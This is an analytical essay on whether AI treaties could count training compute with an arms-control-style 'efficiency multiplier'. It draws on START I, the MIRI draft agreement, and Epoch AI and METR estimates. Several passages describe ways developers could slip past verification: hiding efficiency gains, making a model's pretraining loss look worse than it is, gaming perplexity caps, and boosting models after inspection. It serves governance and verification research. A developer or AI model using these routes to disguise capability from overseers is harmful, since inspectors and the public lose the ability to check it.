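The last column uses a figure from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more capable AI. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP at half their peak speed.

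A multiplier of 36 would rule out some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than the largest run allowed.

A higher multiplier would also make cheating harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A developer would need a cluster of about 10,000 H100s to break the cap within 100 days if the multiplier were 1, and a sixth as many chips if it were 6. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

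If methods really are six times better than the reference, a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips could produce a model that the treaty is meant to prevent, and inspectors have to look for it whatever formula the treaty uses. But if the parties have set M too high, inspectors will be searching for small clusters that pose no such danger.

### Phantom compute

Suppose the best multiplier is 6, the treaty uses 6, and a developer whose methods are a third as efficient as the best has a real multiplier of 2. If this developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, that counts as 6 × 10²⁵ of effective compute under the treaty, but the developer has used only 2 × 10²⁵. The other 4 × 10²⁵ is phantom compute.

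The rule overstates this developer's effective compute by a factor of M ÷ m, which here is three, whatever the size of the run. The largest raw run allowed, 1.7 × 10²⁵, would give the developer an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁵, a third of what the treaty was meant to permit. Reaching the full 10²⁶ would take a raw run of 5 × 10²⁵, which would count as 3 × 10²⁶, three times the limit.

Two-thirds of this developer's attributed total is phantom. Phantom warheads made up only about a fifth of the total in the worse of the Congressional Budget Office's hypothetical forces for the Trident II, and the office expected even that to cause trouble in the Senate. A government whose companies lagged behind would have a much stronger complaint, but the companies would have to reveal how inefficient they were to prove it.

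The rule also rewards catching up, because the developer in the example could triple its efficiency, by invention or by copying a rival, without changing its attributed effective compute. Lowenthal had the same worry about counting every missile at its tested maximum.

### The best efficiency anyone has demonstrated

The Congressional Budget Office's three families of missile rules each suggest a way to set M. The first is to use the highest figure anyone has demonstrated.

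The AI counterpart of a flight test is a training run that reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. A treaty could set M at the largest such ratio anyone had achieved against the reference method.

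To do this, the parties would need verified compute figures for both runs and an agreed test of performance. Agreeing on a test is an obstacle. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or at what stage in a model's life to apply it. Results can also vary widely with the comparison chosen. When Epoch AI looked for models that matched earlier ones using less compute, it found yearly savings ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it considers the method quite unreliable.

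A method's efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In that case, a multiplier measured in small demonstrations would be too low for the runs the treaty is about.

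A full-size demonstration that a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP deserves a multiplier of 6 requires knowing what the reference method achieves with 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless a developer has already trained a model with that method at that scale, the parties have to extrapolate from smaller models.

### A negotiated number for each class

AI negotiators could define classes of training run and bargain over a multiplier for each, as START I's negotiators bargained over warhead numbers for existing missile types. They might give general-purpose language models a multiplier of 6 and medical imaging models a multiplier of 1, because a very efficient tumour detector would not worry them. Under the limit in the example, a developer could then use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a tumour detector.

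The evidence would be each side's declaration of its methods, backed by intelligence and perhaps by reruns of selected training work on computers that both sides trust. Both governments would only have to find the number for each class tolerable, even if the evidence did not settle the class's true efficiency.

The classes would have to be distinguishable, or a developer could train a general-purpose model under the medical label. Satellites could photograph the features that distinguished a Soviet tanker aircraft from a bomber, but inspectors would have to examine a training run's code and data to classify it. The parties would also have to ban training with methods better than the multiplier assumes, as START I banned loading a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it.

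Bargaining can also produce numbers that are too low. START I counted the Minuteman III as carrying fewer warheads than its tested maximum, which was safe enough while inspectors could open the missiles. A government that accepted a low multiplier for its rival would need a comparable way to check.

### A theoretical ceiling

Like the throw-weight calculation for missiles, the third approach is based on what is possible rather than on what anyone has done. For AI, the parties would need a convincing argument that no method could reach a given capability with less than a certain amount of compute.

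Nobody has an argument that would give a usable figure. Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than current models do, and infer that much more data-efficient methods probably exist. Their inference is about data rather than compute, but it is hardly a reason to expect a low ceiling. *The Closing Window* considers whether a single consumer graphics chip might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

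If the parties nevertheless settled on a ceiling of 10,000, the 10²⁶ limit would become a raw cap of 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. That cap might be safe, but it would prohibit nearly all the AI training the treaty was supposed to leave alone.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The closest existing text is the draft by Scher and colleagues. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to run inspections and adjust the rules. Article IV sets these limits:

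- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, no one may train a model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, no one may carry out further training on an existing model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a new training run needs advance approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train freely.

For a monitored run, the developer must hand over its code, training data and compute estimate in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴.

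To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires owners to put any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitored range, but breaking the ban with it would be slow.

The draft contains a worst-case rule for counting operations. Chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision, and a developer might lower its count through its choice of precision. Article II therefore counts total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

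There is no such rule for efficiency. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They set the ban slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models from 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The formula gives a raw cap of 10²⁴ for either a limit of 10²⁶ with a multiplier of 100 or a limit of 10²⁵ with a multiplier of 10. The draft does not choose between these, because its drafters think nobody knows how large a run has to be before the result is dangerous. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but say no one can confidently predict them before training.

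The separate limit on further training works much like a higher multiplier, because each FLOP spent on an existing model counts ten times as heavily against the ban as one spent on a new model. The limit is lower because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using those released models but might stop major improvements to them. The lower limit also leaves less room to evade the ban by declaring a run finished and then continuing it.

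Other provisions are meant to keep efficiency from rising. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. Article VIII restricts research on greatly reducing the compute needed for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. The coalition would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Of these provisions, the approved list is the closest to the arms control practice of tying a missile's warhead number to its hardware, because it specifies the methods to which an efficiency figure would apply.

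The technical body's director can lower the thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the coalition's executive council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

Scher and colleagues cite START I as a precedent for setting limits below current levels, declaring where the controlled items are, and sharing technical data, as the two governments did with missile telemetry. They do not adopt its warhead counting rules.

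### Has anyone proposed an attributed number for AI?

No one appears to have proposed a warhead-style attribution rule for AI efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. The strict limits they list range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, all in raw compute or chip speed, with no adjustment for efficiency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) connects the two fields, but it covers compliance monitoring, and the nuclear systems it examines mainly tracked nuclear materials and delivery vehicles.

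Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply a worst-case presumption to what AI companies do with their compute. They want to limit the compute spent on making AI more capable, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the count. This resembles SALT II's treatment of a single-warhead SS-18 as MIRVed, but it covers only the purpose of the compute and assumes nothing about how much capability each FLOP produces.

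*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute and then move it away from capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, that research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. Because capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, the limit would slow the growth of the efficiency multiplier without anyone having to estimate the multiplier.

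Other proposals would measure the result of training instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A cap on loss needs no multiplier, because the loss already reflects both better methods and more compute. In this respect it resembles New START's count of the warheads actually on each missile.

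However, comparing the scores is harder than counting warheads. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their perplexity per token, so they would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) support such limits but prefer other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. They suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that does without the letter Z and so would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

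Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A developer could comply with a loss limit and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning. A compute rule can cover this stage if the treaty counts the operations in both stages. The MIRI draft does this by including reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run.

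## How quickly an agreed efficiency figure goes out of date

START I entered into force in December 1994 for fifteen years, and the number of warheads attributed to a missile type could stay the same throughout. The Trident II counted as eight warheads at the Washington summit in 1987 and still counted as eight when the treaty expired in 2009. An agreed efficiency multiplier, by contrast, starts to go out of date as soon as a researcher anywhere finds a better way to train a model. How long it stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve, which several groups have tried to measure.

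### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in compute for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019 averages about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rate for text, using more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The 95 percent interval was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

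Epoch AI published its sixfold estimate in December 2025. A single test rarely covers a long period, because models reach full marks within a year or two, so the researchers first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into one capability scale. They then separated what compute contributes from what methods contribute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from a given proportional increase in compute, and b covers everything else, including algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained four models of different sizes in each generation with the same recipe, so the differences between them should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168.

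With k fixed, the researchers could work out b for every other model with a known or estimated training compute. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that rise by k and undoing the logarithm gives e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year.

The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models from one company. Each generation gives a different answer:

| LLaMA generation used | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, most efficient models |
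|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |
| Average | 0.168 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 9-fold (3 to 40) |

With a lower k, extra compute explains less of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to methods. Epoch AI was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

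A worst-case multiplier has to cover the best methods anyone has, so the last column is more relevant to a treaty. The most capable models are not always the most efficiently trained, since a developer can also build a more capable model by spending more. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the efficiency frontier advances ninefold a year.

The method assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale, because the researchers lacked the data to test this. It also excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because their own training compute understates what went into them. A treaty would have to account for these models, either by counting some of the larger model's compute or by using a higher multiplier.

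A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a far higher figure for how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate is close to what the drafters of a treaty with a fixed limit need to know. Commenters raised the problem that newer reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute behind their capabilities.

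### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

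The example limit of 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 1 would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure by 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Compute would still matter for experiments and for producing training data, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

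The disclosure is an upper bound for a group of models, so nobody can calculate a multiplier from it. But it matters for Epoch AI's method, which needs a compute figure for each model. If outsiders had overestimated a 2025 model's compute by a factor of three, its b would be 0.18 too low, which is more than half a year's worth of progress. Overestimating every year's models by the same factor would not change the trend, but if the overestimates have grown, methods have been improving faster than sixfold a year.

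A raw compute figure written into law has already become dated. California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the frontier models they cover. Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a rate of sixfold a year, methods improve by a factor of ten in about fifteen months.

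In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that methods introduced in 2026 gave about three times the effective compute. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using the newer methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how quickly a cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could go from blocking a model to permitting it.

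### A trend that changed speed

Epoch AI's figure describes an average over several years. More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up since.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built with the method above. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

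METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026.

Doubling the rate of progress on this scale greatly increases the yearly multiplier, because the scale rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a speed-up acts as an exponent. If methods had been improving sixfold a year and then began to improve 1.9 times as fast, the yearly factor would become 6^1.9, or about 30. With METR's lowest figure for the speed-up, 1.1, it would be about 7, and with its highest, 2.9, about 180. These conversions may be too low, because if compute grew no faster than before, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. But they apply a relationship that Epoch AI fitted to LLaMA models to a later generation of models trained quite differently, so they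 are better read as a warning of how sensitive the multiplier is to a speed-up than as estimates.

METR probably saw better evidence than this. Its list of material that it could not describe publicly includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which a treaty would need. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That argument would apply at least as strongly to a treaty body that included Chinese inspectors.

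*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss curve, which tracks the perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The curve does not show how much of the decline came from better methods and how much from more compute.

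How quickly an efficiency figure appears to go out of date depends on the measure used. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. A treaty body that tracked efficiency by pretraining loss would have recorded no progress.

### How far apart developers are

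Nobody has published a measurement of how much efficiency multipliers differ between developers at a given time. Measuring this would require the training compute and capability of comparable models from several companies, and the companies keep the compute figures secret.

The nearest public evidence compares models' capability. In late 2025 Epoch AI found that the ten strongest models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. Using its average k, that corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in effective compute, or between 2.7-fold and 5.3-fold using the values from individual LLaMA generations. But a developer with better methods can reach the same effective compute with fewer chips, so the multipliers could differ by more or less than this. The comparison also leaves out weaker developers, who would suffer most from phantom compute.

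McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers but cannot see their data. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks a lower threshold might therefore affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that this would be reasonable. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, a multiplier based on its methods would overstate the effective compute of nearly every other developer, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can determine.

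If the best methods become six times more efficient each year, a developer three months behind needs roughly 1.6 times as much compute for the same result. A developer a year behind needs roughly six times as much, so if a counting rule assumed it used the best methods, it would not actually have five-sixths of the effective compute attributed to it.

### What happens to a figure that nobody updates

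The table shows how far the best developer's real efficiency would exceed the agreed figure if the parties got the multiplier exactly right on the day they signed and never changed it.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as Scher and colleagues assume | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6-fold, Epoch AI's main estimate | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 9-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for the most efficient models | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |

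If efficiency grew sixfold each year for three years, a developer that stayed just under the earlier example's raw cap of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute, and inspectors would still find it in compliance.

Errors in missile warhead counts were much smaller than those that build up in an AI efficiency figure. The Minuteman III was tested with up to 2.3 times as many warheads as were attributed to it. If AI efficiency grows sixfold a year, an agreed multiplier is off by that much in less than six months. The leaders agreed on START I's numbers for existing missiles in December 1987, and the treaty took effect in December 1994. Seven years of sixfold growth is a factor of about 280,000, so an AI treaty that took as long to negotiate and ratify would be obsolete when it took effect.

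The parties could try to build in a margin. A multiplier ten times too high at signature would last about fifteen months, and one a hundred times too high would last about two and a half years. If efficiency were growing thirtyfold a year, the tenfold margin would last eight months.

If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a multiplier meant to last fifteen years, the term of START I, would have to start at about 470 billion, even if the best methods at signature were no better than the reference. The raw cap would then be about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 chip performs in a fifth of a second. Sixfold annual growth for fifteen years is hardly plausible, but no government could safely predict when it would stop.

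### Updating the figure every year

The obvious remedy is to revise the multiplier on a schedule. START I allowed the number of warheads attributed to a missile to fall but never to rise. The multiplier would instead rise, since developers do not forget better methods, and it should fall only if the parties learned that they had set it too high.

One way to re-index is to extrapolate the trend and raise the multiplier sixfold each year. The parties would know years in advance what their companies could do, and nobody would need to see anyone's methods. But the trend has shifted several times. Epoch AI analysed past capability scores and found that the pace of growth had roughly doubled from April 2024. A forecast made that September would still have fallen slightly short, probably because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards.

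Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If an extrapolated multiplier turns out to be too low, dangerous runs will have been let through before anyone discovers the error.

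The alternative is to wait for evidence, which takes time. In Epoch AI's tests on simulated data, its method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, provided all models sped up together. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

Real evidence arrives later than simulated evidence because the newest models are not public. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, the strongest model it has released. By November its best internal model scored about seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on its capability index. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's report appeared thirteen months after the acceleration it described began. A treaty body that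 waited for such a report would have been behind by a factor of about seven at the old pace.

Waiting also does not remove the need to forecast, because the parties have to set the multiplier for the year ahead. Let m be the best measured multiplier, g the yearly growth in efficiency, a the age of the evidence in years when the update takes effect, and t the time in years until the next update. To remain an upper bound until then, the agreed figure has to be at least

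M = m × g^(a + t)

With evidence six months old, yearly updates and sixfold annual growth, M has to be about 15 times the best multiplier anyone has measured. If growth is actually threefold, M will be nearly three times too high by the end of the year, and if it is thirtyfold, M will be eleven times too low. Quarterly updates would cut the required margin from 15 to about 4, but the parties would have to collect fresh evidence and agree on it four times a year.

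The evidence needed to update the figure probably exists. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and argues that they should publish more of the data. Under a treaty, though, a company that reported a breakthrough would raise the multiplier for everyone, itself included, and would show its rivals that the breakthrough was possible, so its best course would be to say nothing and keep training under the old figure.

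Governments might also resist updates, since each one tightens the caps on their own companies. In the MIRI draft, an emergency change to the thresholds lapses if the United States or China vetoes it. A re-indexing clause could reverse that default, so that the multiplier rises with the trend unless the council agrees otherwise. A veto would then let the limit keep tightening.

The limits of inspection also constrain re-indexing. Two sixfold updates would shrink the example's cluster from 1,950 H100s to 54, well inside the range where Scher and colleagues expect serious difficulty.

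Finally, developers under a falling cap would keep discovering methods that they could not fully use. Larsen and colleagues make this objection to a cap on pretraining loss, and it applies equally to a re-indexed compute cap. Rivals could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the limit and catch up very quickly. After three sixfold updates, a government that left the treaty and went back to the original raw compute cap could train at 216 times the agreed limit on effective compute without buying more chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress in pretraining methods, which would slow the efficiency gains that force the parties to re-index.

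## Which conditions of the missile rule hold for AI

Even if the parties revised an efficiency multiplier every few months, it would be a safe upper bound only if AI met conditions like those that made a missile's tested maximum a safe one. Militaries tested what they relied on, rivals could watch the tests, the maximum was a property of the hardware, and weight physically limited it. Only the first condition, testing before relying, clearly holds for AI, and it helps a rival very little.

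### Tests that nobody else sees

AI developers do test their methods before depending on them. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so developers have good reason to test a new method on small models first, and hardly any would use an untried one in a frontier-sized run. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

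Years of testing separated building a missile from relying on it, but an AI developer can measure a new model in private and put it to work the same day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A company can use a model this way without releasing it. If a rival mainly fears that a developer's models will speed up the developer's research, that speedup can start before any outsider knows the model exists.

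Reliability also matters less for AI than for missiles. A missile has to work the one time its owner fires it, which is why Harold Brown thought it needed 20 to 30 test flights. A model can attempt the same task many times. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites research showing that more attempts raise the share of problems with at least one correct answer, although this helps only if someone can tell which answer is correct. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, thirty attempts will produce at least one solution 96 percent of the time. Such a model is useful for any task whose answers are easy to check, even though no military would deploy a missile with the same success rate.

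### Nothing for radar to follow

American radar could detect a Soviet missile releasing its reentry vehicles. But an AI efficiency gain happens inside a computer program, and a cluster looks much the same from outside whether its training method is excellent or poor. Inspectors searching for secret uranium enrichment can look for the distinctive particles that centrifuges scatter. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

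Outsiders therefore learn about efficiency mostly when a company decides to tell them. Cotra and Denain interpret OpenAI's loss curve as showing that the company's pretraining progress sped up sharply in February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the curve until late November. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration", because the data gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report.

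Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts by acknowledging that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company proposes to report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. All three would be useful to a treaty body, but none measures training efficiency.

Governments could agree to disclose how efficient AI training runs are, as START I required each side to share telemetry from missile flight tests. But a rival who learns why a training run was so efficient can often use the same method, whereas an American engineer could not build a Soviet missile just from knowing how fast it accelerated.

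Daley borrows a contrast between missile silos and fermenters from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector who enters the plant will see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI computing between these cases. A large cluster is visible, like a silo, but inspecting the methods that run on it without exposing secrets is as hard as inspecting the contents of a fermenter.

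The people who work at AI companies may be the best remaining source of information. Three of the six checks that Baker and four co-authors propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they work less well when a violation involves few people or when those people are loyal. Only a few people may know about a new training method.

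### Released models as flight tests

Outsiders get one regular view of AI progress because companies sell access to their models. Anyone can run a released model on a public benchmark, as often as they like, and the developer cannot encrypt the result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a capability score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an error range of 152 to 158. Such measurements also showed progress speeding up in 2024, first on Epoch AI's index and then, that October, on METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete, which began to rise 40 percent faster.

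Under a treaty, inspectors could also use a model's public scores to estimate how efficient its developer was, without seeing the code. Suppose they had verified that a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its scores matched what the reference method would achieve with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's multiplier would then be 6. The ability to make this estimate for each release is the best reason to think that AI could meet the visibility condition.

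The Soviet Union had to fly a missile where American sensors could track it to find out whether it worked, but an AI developer can learn nearly everything it needs from private tests. Releasing the model is a separate commercial decision. The strongest models stay inside the companies for months, and some may never be released. A treaty would make companies more reluctant to release them, because a high score on a released model would reveal a breakthrough they had reason to hide.

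Benchmarks also have a maximum score, whereas radar could follow ten reentry vehicles or fourteen. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, the test shows only that they can do at least that much. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on the models' risk, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Such problems would leave room for higher scores, but a model's failure to solve one is weak evidence of a limit, because a better prompt or more computation might have produced a solution.

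A company can also make its model look weak in ways that a missile designer could not. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a company could change training to make a model's pretraining loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside for the company. A military could keep its tested maximum low only by not flight-testing the full load, which left it less sure that the full load would work.

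### Methods that run on any cluster

A government that wanted to put extra warheads on its missiles needed a platform with more places for each missile. A training method consists of code, data and know-how. A developer that has a better method can use it on any cluster with suitable chips, and so can anyone who copies it.

Some plans for slowing AI accept this and rely on monitoring compute clusters. backslashN describes one, Plan A, which treated publishing better algorithms as safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. After Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took, including reinforcement learning, backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

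START I could require a government to destroy the old platforms when it removed warheads from a missile, but if a company deletes its copy of a training program, its engineers will still know how the method works.

### Improving a finished model

A model could keep improving after its training ended and an inspector recorded its final compute count. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of 16 ways to enhance a pretrained model found that they generally needed less than one percent of the pretraining compute. They improved the model about as much as five times more pretraining compute would have.

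In the earlier example, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and a multiplier of 6 gave a raw cap of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer with the best methods trains a model just under that cap and then enhances it, its compute count rises by less than one percent, but the model performs like one with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, five times the limit. To cover such gains in advance, the parties would need a multiplier of 30, which lowers the raw cap to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

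The MIRI draft agreement's limits on further training would probably not cover this either. Developers may train freely below 10²² FLOP, which is one percent of the agreement's 10²⁴ ceiling.

Developers also keep finding new enhancements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these enhancements triple efficiency each year, on top of the gains from better training algorithms. If all of that gain applied to older models, then two years after inspectors approved a model, it would perform as if it had been trained with nine times the compute. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some enhancements work best on newer models.

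Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the largest recent gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

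Inspectors could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a single multiplier might not suit both it and pretraining. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining, developers under a cap will shift compute towards reinforcement learning, and a multiplier based on pretraining will be too low. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

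Daley notes that a model can also gain new capabilities without a new training run by using more computation on each answer, which AI researchers call inference compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) draws on a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that halving either training or inference compute and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, a developer held to half the training compute it wanted could make up the difference by doubling inference compute. It would need the extra compute each time it used the model, and the substitution may not work for every kind of task.

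Two experiments from October 2026 give an idea of the size of such gains:

- In *TasteVal* (2026), researchers measured how efficiently models use computing power when they choose AI experiments to run. Claude Opus 5.0 did better the more it reasoned. A setup that reasoned even longer than its maximum setting was 1.38 times as efficient, for 53 percent more total cost. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last step may have gained nothing.
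- Rodionov changed one instruction to an AI agent, encouraging it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a simple script told it to carry on. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four setups. On a test of practical command-line tasks, the changes were small and went both ways.

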